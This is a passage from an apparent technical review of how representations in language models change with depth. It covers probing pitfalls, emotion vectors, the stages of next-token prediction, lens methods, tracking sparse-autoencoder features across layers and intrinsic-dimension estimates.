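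Accuracy can also mislead. At the first layer, the CommonClaim probe was right 74% of the time, but its F1 score, which is low if a probe misses most of the positive cases, was only 0.05. The probe had apparently learned to give the more common answer almost every time, so the early plateau is not evidence of early understanding. For STSA in LLaMA-7B, accuracy instead understated what the model represented. At a quarter of the depth, the probe scored 51%, about the same as guessing, yet it would have ranked a random positive review above a random negative one 91% of the time. The layer already contained the information, but the probe had drawn the line between positive and negative in the wrong place.

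### Abstract, difficult or dependent on context?

Jin and colleagues conclude that more complex concepts need deeper layers. A concept might appear later because it is more abstract, because the dataset contains harder examples, or because the answer depends on more of the text. These three factors tend to occur together.

A probe might be used to tell whether the writer liked the film in the sentences "The film was wonderful" and "Wonderful, another three hours of watching paint dry". In the first sentence, the word "wonderful" is enough. In the second, which is sarcastic, the same word suggests the wrong answer, and the right one depends on combining it with the rest of the sentence and with the knowledge that nobody enjoys watching paint dry. If the probe succeeded at layer 8 for the plain sentence and only at layer 16 for the sarcastic one, that would not show that sarcasm is more abstract,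 because the concept being probed, the writer's opinion, is the same in both. The difference could arise because the sarcastic sentence is harder and needs more context.

In the sarcasm dataset, the task is instead to detect whether a headline is sarcastic, and the expected delay does not appear. The prompted models reached only 66% accuracy, compared with 91% to 94% on the film reviews. Yet at a quarter of Gemma-7B's depth, the probe detected sarcasm almost as well as it detected sentiment. The probe may have relied on the style of satirical headlines, since it reached 72% accuracy even at the first layer. Detecting sarcasm from an early layer is therefore not evidence that the model already represents what the writer meant.

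Difficulty can delay a concept even when the level of abstraction stays about the same. Cities and Counterfact both test whether a probe can tell if a factual statement is true, and the Counterfact examples that Jin and colleagues print are also about places, such as one that puts Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. A quarter of the way through the layers, the probe was 95% accurate on Cities and 70% on Counterfact. The researchers also put the meaningless string "aaa" or "bbb" at random in front of each text, which made the texts no more abstract. In Gemma-2B, accuracy on film reviews and sarcasm then rose more slowly and levelled off in later layers.

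Conversely, Cities, IMDb and STSA are about equally easy for the prompted models, although the truth of a statement and the opinion of a reviewer are rather different concepts. In Gemma-7B, accuracy on all three datasets came within five points of its peak by a quarter of the way through the layers. This is a rough comparison of three datasets in one model, but it provides no evidence that abstraction matters when difficulty is similar.

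Difficulty doesn't fully explain the order either. Prompted models are less accurate on sarcasm than on StrategyQA and Counterfact, yet a probe succeeds on sarcasm at much earlier layers. Jin and colleagues still class sarcasm as easy because they also sort the datasets by how early a probe succeeds. This makes the finding that probes succeed earlier on easy tasks partly true by definition.

The late tasks may all require several steps. To solve Coinflip, a model has to work out who flipped the coin and then whether the number of flips is odd or even. Whether a coin shows heads is not a very abstract idea, but the answer depends on earlier results, and information in a transformer flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so the answer has to come in a later layer. StrategyQA questions also require combining several facts. This explanation would fit the curves, but the experiment did not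 vary the number of steps while keeping everything else the same.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from the probe by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Giving each text its own random label is less useful, because no probe could predict the labels of new texts at any layer. If a probe predicts the word labels well at some layer, the identity of the words is easily accessible there, and a probe for sentiment might succeed by learning a list of positive and negative words. Jin and colleagues checked their results with noise and with less precise model weights, but not with random labels.

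Shuffling the words of each text would test for the same shortcut more directly. If a probe could still tell good reviews from bad ones after shuffling, it would not need grammar, and its success in early layers would be weak evidence that those layers represent the meaning of sentences. Neither the BERT pipeline study nor Jin and colleagues reported such a test. Tenney and colleagues did compare their probes with a baseline that uses only the word embeddings, and the expected layer excludes whatever that baseline already gets right. This removes the contribution of individual words, but not that of short phrases and other shallow cues that BERT could pick up in its first few layers.

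To isolate abstraction, researchers would have to compare abstract and concrete concepts matched for context length and difficulty for the model. Slobodkin and colleagues matched context length, and Jin and colleagues measured difficulty but didn't match it. A 2026 study of emotion concepts took another approach, keeping the wording nearly constant and changing only the meaning.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

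In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics, and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For each story they averaged the vectors from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. The vector for "desperate" is the average over all stories about desperate characters minus the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral texts, because these could otherwise influence the result.

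Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. There, the emotion vectors respond to emotions that the text never names. When a user wrote that a dog had died that morning after fourteen years, the "sad" vector matched the model's activations. To control for wording, they changed only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion vectors changed in strength as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Since the other words stayed the same, emotional wording can't explain the change, and the model must have combined the number with some knowledge about the drug.

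The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the output. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from formatting tables to defrauding elderly people. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

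Next they took half of the activities and added an emotion vector to the residual stream at the words describing each one. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size and direction of the effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85), which suggests that the effect depended on the particular emotion and wasn't just the result of a large disturbance. However, the intervention was strong, since each added vector was half as long as the average residual-stream vector at that layer. They claim only that the model's representations of emotions influence what it writes, not that it feels anything.

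They measured and changed activations in the middle layers, which their analyses had identified as affecting the choice. This gives causal evidence about emotion at a particular depth, which the probes of Jin and colleagues cannot provide, but it doesn't show where the emotion first becomes readable. An added vector can influence the output only if later layers can still use it, so the middle of the stack may be a good place to intervene even if the emotion becomes readable much earlier. The choice of a layer at two thirds of the depth is also consistent with film sentiment being readable at one quarter. Sofroniew and colleagues chose that layer because they found that it represents the emotion behind the words the model is about to write, whereas a sentiment probe only has to recognise the opinion in a text the model has already read.

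## What do the early, middle and late layers of a language model do?

A probe shows what a layer contains, but not how the layer helps the model choose the next word. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that autoregressive models choose the next word in four stages. Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names (detokenization), and the next layers add information about what those words mean in context (feature engineering). Later layers turn this information into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and the last few rule out the weaker candidates (residual sharpening). The June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families, with 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters.

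### The four stages

Suppose a text begins "In The Terminator, Arnold Schwarzenegger" and the model splits the surname into "Schwarz", "en" and "egger". The model has to predict the next word from the vector at "egger", which at first represents only that fragment.

In the first stage, attention heads would copy information from "Arnold", "Schwarz" and "en" to "egger", whose vector would then represent the whole name. To find heads that do this, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form one word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that do not end in such a word. In Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, they found a head in layer 2 that links the last token of a word mainly to its first token, and that showed no such pattern in the other sequences. They also found that attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers and declines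 with depth, which is consistent with the early layers assembling words.

In the second stage, the vector at "egger" would gain features such as "film actor" and "subject of the sentence". Lad and colleagues tested for this kind of information by training probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The peaks were only a little above 60%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the test is better evidence of where the information is than of how well the models represent it. In this stage, the logit lens still gave predictions with high entropy, meaning that the probability was spread over many tokens.

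The third stage begins around the middle of the model, where the logit-lens predictions start to become more definite and closer to the model's final prediction. Lad and colleagues measure the remaining difference with the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. At "egger", words such as "plays" and "stars" would move up the list.

The researchers attribute much of this change to prediction neurons. Each neuron in a feedforward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. Most neurons have small effects spread across many tokens. A prediction neuron has a large positive effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest, while a suppression neuron has a large negative effect on a few tokens. The effects of both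 types have high kurtosis (a few extreme values), with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons. Prediction neurons first appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth.

"Ensembling" is the idea that many such neurons each contribute part of the prediction. To test it, Lad and colleagues chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained probes on their activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The comparison with the model is a little unfair, because the probes were trained for this one question and the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary, so the advantage of groups over single neurons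 is better evidence for ensembling.

In the fourth stage, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. At "egger", suppression neurons might lower the score of "governed", which fits the information the model has stored about Schwarzenegger but not a sentence about a film. The feedforward modules also add larger vectors to the stream towards the end of the model. When Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice, repeating layers from the second half of the model made the final prediction more definite, though not necessarily more accurate. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results.

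### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues arrived at the four stages after deleting layers one at a time and swapping neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also deleted layers from Microsoft's Phi models. In a model with five layers, deleting the third gives the order 1-2-4-5, and swapping it with the fourth gives 1-2-4-3-5. They did not train any of the models further to adapt to the change.

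The models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy. This range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer ruined every model's predictions. The affected models spread the probability over very many words rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though hardly any in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer extends the embedding, which translates each token into the form that the rest of the model uses. The unfamiliar input to the later layers could ruin the prediction by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the first layer joins tokens into words.

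In the middle layers, swaps did less damage than deletions. The residual stream suggests why. If f₃ and f₄ stand for what layers 3 and 4 add to a vector h, the normal order gives

h + f₃(h) + f₄(h + f₃(h))

and the swapped order gives

h + f₄(h) + f₃(h + f₄(h))

The two sums are nearly equal if neither layer's output depends much on what the other has just added. A deletion removes one of the contributions altogether. The mild effect of swaps therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers work fairly independently of each other, and Lad and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same in vision transformers. (How many layers a model can lose at once is a separate question, since these experiments changed only one layer or one pair at a time.)

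These results support dividing the layers into a sensitive beginning, a robust middle and, in some models, a sensitive end. They don't distinguish feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because both occur in the robust middle.

### When does the prediction take shape?

The boundary between those two stages depends mainly on the logit lens and the neuron counts, which both use the model's output matrix. If an early layer stores a prediction in other directions, the logit lens can miss it, and neurons that write in those directions won't count as prediction neurons. Both measurements could therefore place the boundary at the midpoint even if the model had started to form its prediction much earlier.

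Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found signs of such an early start. They trained a correction for each layer, as in the tuned lens, on 226 million tokens of text. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the corrected lens predicted the model's final choice at the first layer for about 20% of tokens. The logit lens predicted almost none of these choices until the final part of the model.

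However, some of the 20% may come from the lens itself. During training, the lens could learn that "of" often precedes "the", and then predict "the" from a vector that contains only the current word. A lens trained on the embeddings alone would show how much this contributes. The rise in the share across the eight models, from 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers, is more informative because it suggests that these layers add something useful for prediction. Feature engineering and prediction probably overlap more than the four stages suggest.

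By contrast, Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, report a sharp switch from processing the context to forming a prediction. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", one for each combination of a starting month and an interval from one to twelve months. The Llama model answered 95% of the prompts correctly, the Mistral model 85% and the Qwen model 70%.

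Haim and McNamee then changed the activations at a single layer in two different ways:

- To change the input, they took the average vector for another month, say May, subtracted the average vector for March, and added the difference at the word "March". If the model uses the changed vector, its answer should move from July to September.
- To change the prediction, they worked at the last token, "is". They took the average vector there over all prompts that the model answers with September, subtracted the average for those it answers with July, and added the difference.

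The effect of each change is how far it raised September's score relative to July's. If July was 3 points ahead before the change and September is 2 points ahead afterwards, the effect is 5 points. Changing the input had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the prediction had the larger effect in roughly the last third. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month had the same effect in the early layers.

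This is causal evidence, which the logit lens can't provide, but the switch may have a simpler cause. Every prompt ends in the same word, "is". Before attention has brought information about the month to that position, the vectors there should be almost the same for all answers, so the difference between two averages is close to zero and adding it has little effect. Once the information has arrived, changing the word "March" comes too late to affect the answer. The experiment may therefore show when attention moves the relevant information to the last token in this task, and the timing could differ in another. However, Haim and McNamee point to a similar pattern across earlier studies, in which interventions based on the input worked best in early layers and those based on the output worked best in late ones.

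The layer where a prediction settles also varies from token to token within a single text, according to several studies cited in *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026). If each prediction settled abruptly, but at layers spread evenly from 10 to 20, an average over all tokens would change gradually between those layers. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their stages describe such averages, that individual tokens may take different paths, and that one layer can contribute to several stages.

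### What the middle layers hold besides the next word

A model sometimes needs information that is neither in the current word nor in the next one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such information in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare part of the model's activity to the global workspace in a theory from neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that is available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan that comes to mind but has no access to the circuits that adjust posture. The researchers are comparing function, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

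Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change at layer l would do to the last layer L:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The change occurs at token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average is taken over positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a vector at layer l by J(l) and then applying the model's output step gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. If J(l) left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, and the researchers found that it tends to give the answer and omit intermediate results.

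In one experiment, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the vector at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", at each layer. The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" and then "seven" in later layers. It switched to "edly", the fragment the model had to write next, only in the last few layers. The middle layers were thus calculating something unrelated to the word being copied, so "prediction ensembling" is too narrow a description of them.

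In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives almost no meaningful words in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, it often shows concepts that persist over several tokens, and after that it mostly shows the next token. The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4% of the depth apart, and note that this spacing makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. They also note that the change is more gradual in some models.

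The early layers may also contain concepts that the lens can't read. For instance, Jin and colleagues' probes could tell positive from negative film reviews a quarter of the way through Gemma-7B. Gurnee and colleagues checked the 38% boundary without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They then varied the proportions and recorded which country's vector was closer to the vector at that position. In early layers, the vector followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% onwards, it was close to one country's vector or the other's, and it switched abruptly as the proportions changed. Something in the model's processing therefore does seem to change around that depth, at least for country names. The switch might be less abrupt in ordinary text, which never contains blended embeddings.

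The researchers also tested whether the model uses the words that the lens shows. At each position, they removed the ten strongest lens directions from a range of layers. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less than the two-step answers. These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the middle layers represent lies outside the workspace.

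Some of the concepts in the middle layers may also be shared between languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models translating single words, for example from French into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word was often more probable than the Chinese one, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the end. The researchers suggest that the model passes through a space of concepts that is closer to English than to other languages. But the logit lens can only produce items from the vocabulary, so it would give an English word whether the model had translated into English first or held a language-neutral concept with a vector that happened to be closest to that word.

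An example from Claude Opus 4.5 fits the idea of shared concepts. After the model received fabricated search results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese character for "fake". The words in these layers therefore need not all belong to one language. However, one example is weak evidence for shared concepts, and related words could appear together because their vectors are similar.

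### How universal are the stages?

Lad and colleagues call their stages "universal", although the conference version of their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), describes them as a hypothesis. The largest model they studied has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later studies found a similar sequence in larger models but put the boundaries between stages at different depths.

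| Study | Models | Boundaries (relative depth) | What changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models, up to 6.9 billion parameters | about 50% and 90% | prediction neurons appear, then decline |
| Haim and McNamee | 3 models, 7 to 8 billion | about 67% | changing the prediction works better than changing the input |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 8 models, 1 to 32 billion | about 20% and 79% | the directions that carry the prediction become stable, then change again |
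| Gurnee and colleagues | mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38% and 92% | words in the Jacobian lens become meaningful, then turn into the next token |

The studies measure different things, so their boundaries don't have to match, and "the middle layers" can refer to different parts of a model. A layer at 30% of the depth is in the long middle phase according to Lombardo and colleagues, but comes before the workspace in Claude.

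The number of stages also depends partly on the method. Lombardo and colleagues compared the directions that their lens uses in neighbouring layers. The similarity rises at first, stays high through most of the model and falls towards the end. They then looked for one boundary in the first half of the model and one in the second, which can only produce three phases. Simple curves with a single hump fit the similarities closely in most models, so the rise and fall are well supported, but finding three phases this way is not evidence against a fourth stage.

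Model families differ in the details. Lad and colleagues list a large contribution from attention as a sign of the first stage, but Lombardo and colleagues found that the relative sizes of the attention and feedforward outputs in the early layers differed between the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in some layers are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues don't isolate the causes of these differences.

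The proportions also change with depth, and the early phase takes up a smaller share of a deeper model. For every ten extra layers in a larger Qwen2.5 model, Lombardo and colleagues assign about nine to the middle phase and one to the early phase. In OLMo 2, about six go to the middle phase and between two and three to the early phase. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in two Qwen models matched best at the same relative depth. This may hold for most layers but be misleading near the beginning and end.

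## Does a concept stay the same feature from layer to layer?

Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so each layer has its own dictionary of features. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, feature 14548 of layer 24 responds to terms from particle physics. Layer 23's features are numbered independently, so its dictionary may have a particle-physics feature under another number or no such feature at all. To say whether a feature persists, splits or disappears, researchers need a rule for when entries in different dictionaries count as the same feature.

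The existing rules can give different answers, partly because dictionaries vary even for the same model, as Suresh and colleagues found for CLIP. So if a feature has no match in the next layer, the cause may be the dictionaries rather than the model.

### Comparing directions

One rule compares the directions that make up the dictionaries. The cosine similarity of two features with directions d and e is

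cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, pair each feature with the feature of the previous layer that has the highest cosine similarity to it. This takes only the autoencoders' weights and no text. They also search the dictionaries for the outputs of the layer's attention and feedforward modules, which gives four possible origins:

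| Similar feature in the previous layer? | Similar feature in a module's output? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the feature persists from the previous layer |
| yes | yes | the feature persists, and a module has processed it |
| no | yes | a module has created the feature in this layer |
| no | no | unexplained |

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) uses a stricter rule that pairs the features of two layers one to one, so that the paired weights differ as little as possible overall. It chains these matches to follow features across more layers, and hypothesizes that the chains become less reliable with distance. A language model then compared the descriptions of matched features along 100 chains, each 16 layers long. Laptev and colleagues cite this work for the finding that most features in the residual stream change little across layers.

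Neither rule can count every kind of change. If a feature splits in two, one-to-one matching can follow only one of the halves. Laptev and colleagues' rule can trace both halves to the same predecessor, but because it works backwards and keeps only the best match, it misses features that vanish and treats a merger of two features as the continuation of one.

To see where features come from, Laptev and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of web text, stories, mathematics and code through Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 layers, numbered from 0, with about 16,000 features in each dictionary. For every active feature, they recorded which of its closest matches were active on the same token. The origins were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share of features came from the previous layer alone. After layer 18, in roughly the last quarter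 of the model, the feedforward networks created fewer new features.

Two features could have similar directions without one depending on the other, so at layers 6, 12 and 18 the researchers subtracted a predecessor's contribution from the activations and checked whether the later feature stopped activating. Removing the closest match worked better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so cosine similarity gives some information about causal dependence. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing one weakened it less, presumably because the others still supported it.

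The rule remains in dispute, and *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) is about its failures. One possible difficulty is gradual rotation. If a concept's direction turned by 15 degrees at every layer, always the same way, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers would be 0.97, but after six layers the direction would be at right angles to the original, with a similarity of zero. Whether the concept counts as the same feature would then depend on whether one compares neighbouring or distant layers. CKA would stay the same if all the activations rotated together, so two layers can be similar under CKA and still have few directions in common.

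### Comparing activations

A second rule matches features that are active on the same tokens, regardless of their directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and correlate the strengths of features in different layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) does this and lists pairs of features from neighbouring layers with their similarity scores. A layer-2 feature for brands such as HTC and a layer-3 feature for computer brands and components score 0.58, and the concept seems to become broader. A feature for "cantonment" and one for "Cantonese" score 0.46, probably because of their similar spelling. A feature for the basketball player Carmelo Anthony and one for geographical locations score 0.31.

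Two features with a middling score can therefore represent related concepts, respond to similar strings of letters, or have no obvious connection. Even highly correlated features may represent different properties that always occur together in the chosen text. Laptev and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicted well which features were active together in Gemma 2 2B, so matching by cosine similarity and matching by correlation probably agree in many cases.

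### One dictionary for all layers

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) avoids the matching problem by training one autoencoder on the vectors from every layer. Each feature then has the same direction throughout the model, so the researchers can see which layers it is active in. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information by default.

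Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but in a single prompt, most were active at only one. To measure the difference, Lawson and colleagues turned each feature's activations into a distribution over layers. For example, a feature with strength 1 at layer 4 and strength 3 at layer 5 has a quarter of its distribution on layer 4 and three quarters on layer 5. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer.

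Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 10 for another, with equal strength. Its average layer is 6 and its variance over both tokens is 16, but its variance for each token is zero. The real features came close to this pattern. A typical feature's variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, while its variance at a single token was about 1% to 10% of its own total. Because variance squares the distances, a feature at about 10% could still be active over several neighbouring layers for a single token.

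If a feature's direction rotates from layer to layer, a fixed dictionary entry would soon stop matching it, which could make the feature look short-lived. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate each layer's vectors into a format closer to the last layer's. At single tokens, features were then active in somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Features may also look short-lived because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest per vector, so a feature can drop out when others grow stronger, even if its information is still in the residual stream.

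A shared dictionary is a stricter test of persistence than direction matching, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the claim that most features persist. The same entry has to be active on the same token in both layers, whereas direction matching needs only a similar entry in the next layer's dictionary. If a concept's direction changes gradually, the concept could move from one shared entry to another even though direction matching would find a close match between every pair of neighbouring layers. The evidence is also weaker for the newer models, because the autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with about 10% in the Pythia models.

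### Crosscoders

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder reads a token's vectors from several layers at once and computes a single set of feature strengths:

f = σ(W(1)h(1) + W(2)h(2) + … + b)

Here the W's are learned matrices, b is a constant vector, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each layer from the same strengths, but with directions specific to that layer:

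h(l) ≈ c(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

where c(l) is another constant vector. A concept can therefore rotate and remain one feature. If the feature matters only in layers 5 to 8, its vectors d(l) should be long in those layers and close to zero elsewhere, so their lengths show how long it lasts.

According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), crosscoders make it possible to track features across layers, while separate autoencoders for each layer require a lot of computation and often learn redundant features. If that redundancy arises because the separate autoencoders learn the same features, it suggests that those features persist from layer to layer.

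But a crosscoder partly builds in the persistence it is used to measure. It gives each feature one strength per token for all layers, so it can't show the same feature at layer 2 for one word and at layer 10 for another. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design, which joined the vectors from all layers into one, but dropped it because it didn't let them plot a feature's activity over depth. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both an early vector, which mostly represents the word itself, and a late one, which may represent much of its context. Their autoencoder fixes each feature's direction and lets its strength vary with depth, while a crosscoder does the reverse. Estimates of how many layers a feature lasts will depend on which design is used.

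### Concepts with several peaks

Researchers who already know which concept they want to follow don't need a dictionary. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026), an independent researcher, measured how well each layer separates texts with a concept from texts without it. The results here come from version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, which retracts several claims from version 1.

If A and B are the two groups of texts, the separation at layer l is

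S(l) = ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖ / √(½(v(A) + v(B)))

where v is a group's variance, added up over all coordinates. If the two means are 6 units apart and both groups have a variance of 9, the separation is 6 / 3 = 2. The measure needs no trained probe, but it can mislead. A few coordinates with very large variance can dominate v, so two layers with the same S may differ in how easily a classifier could tell the groups apart.

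Henry calculated this curve for 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. He divided each curve at the low points between its peaks and called each segment a concept allocation zone, so every layer belongs to a zone. On average, a concept had 2.20 zones per model. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, for example, order in time peaked at layers 4 and 12.

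The number of zones depends heavily on how small a peak can be and still count. In GPT-2 XL, the seven concepts had seven zones in total when a peak had to stand out by 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten when 0.5% was enough. Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts. The texts for moral valence also contrast good with bad instead of the concept's presence with its absence.

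When a curve had two peaks, Henry compared the directions that separate the groups at each peak. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The directions are related but far from identical. They could belong to two different features or to one feature that rotates from layer to layer, and Henry's data don't show which.

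The direction at the early peak was no closer than the one at the late peak to the embeddings of telltale words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The similarity was about 0.02 at both peaks. Henry had predicted that the early direction would be closer, as it should be if the early peak reflects such words and the late peak reflects the meaning of the whole text.

### From Chinese names to judging a statement

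Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, describe the features that Gemma-2-9B uses on one question from LogiQA, a set of logic problems. The question is about the decline of folk art in Beijing, and the correct answer is that folk culture needs protection. The model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. At each of the model's 42 layers, numbered from 0, the researchers looked for features that were active at the answer both times. They then removed all of these shared features at that layer and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

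| Layer | What one of the shared features responds to | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | names connected with China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | 0.67 |
| 11 | Chinese names in Latin letters | 0.67 |
| 16 | abstract nouns for institutions and social processes | 0.21 |
| 21 | exam-style text, often a translation from Chinese | 0.36 |
| 32 | claims about whether a statement is correct | 0.66 |
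| 41 | academic terms for cultural heritage and archaeology | 0.67 |

The features shift from the topic of the question towards the task of judging an answer, then return to the topic in the last layer. This resembles the order that probes find in language models, but it is one illustrative case, and Wang and colleagues picked the features by hand for their relevance to the question. They report a similar progression for one question from each of three other datasets, again with hand-picked features.

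They also did not match features between layers, so the table shows six different features and doesn't establish that the one for judging statements developed from the one for Chinese names. Testing that would require tracing the later feature backwards, as Laptev and colleagues do in the smaller Gemma model. The fall in probability reflects all of a layer's shared features together, so it doesn't show that the listed feature mattered. A language model wrote the descriptions from examples in the same set of problems, which may be why several descriptions mention exams or academic language.

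### Is there a best layer for a concept?

Many studies measure a concept or intervene on it at the layer where it is easiest to separate. If the concept formed around that layer, that layer should also be a good place to remove it. Henry predicted that removing a concept's direction in the middle of its zone would suppress the concept most with the least damage to the model's other abilities.

The prediction failed. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removing a concept worked about equally well at every layer after it had formed and did the least damage in late layers, so the best place to remove it was after the zone. The choice of layer mattered more in the Qwen and Gemma models. None of Henry's seven predictions held up in version 2.

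Choosing a later layer by rule doesn't help much either. Henry found that a direction from just after the zone made a more precise probe than one from the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. But it beat a control at matched depth in only 263 (53%), so most of the advantage seems to come from using a deeper layer.

Laptev and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics and tried to keep scientific topics out of the text. They started from ten features in layers 3 to 24, for topics such as gravity and dark matter, and used direction matching to find related features in other layers. Weakening the features in all layers up to a given point removed the topic with less harm to the text than weakening those in one layer. A large change at one layer can push activations outside their usual range, which several small changes may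 avoid. When they instead strengthened a topic in many layers, the text often became less coherent.

Choosing a single best layer is therefore reasonable for a particular purpose, such as training a probe on a given model and kind of text, but it does not accurately describe where a concept is. The same feature can be active at different depths for different words, and a concept can have two peaks with quite different directions. A probe trained at one peak may miss much of what the model represents at the other.

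## How does the geometry of representations change with depth?

Researchers can study individual features, which are directions in a layer's vector space, or they can study all of the layer's vectors together as a cloud with one point per input. They measure how many dimensions the cloud has and which points lie close together. In many transformers, the estimated number of dimensions rises in the early layers, peaks and then falls. Two studies disagree about whether abstract information appears at the peak or after it, and a 2026 paper argues that the estimates don't track the cloud's true dimension at all.

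### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in it. Suppose a set of photographs shows the same red ball, with only its position and size changing. Two coordinates for position and one for size identify each photograph, so the intrinsic dimension is 3, even though ViT-Base represents each photograph with vectors of 768 numbers. The points may lie on a curved surface, so counting the straight directions in which they vary can give a higher number.

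TwoNN, a method that Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. It assumes that the density of points is constant over such short distances. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere at random in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within a smaller radius r is (r/r₂)ᵈ. For the ratio of the two distances, this gives

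P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = 1/μᵈ

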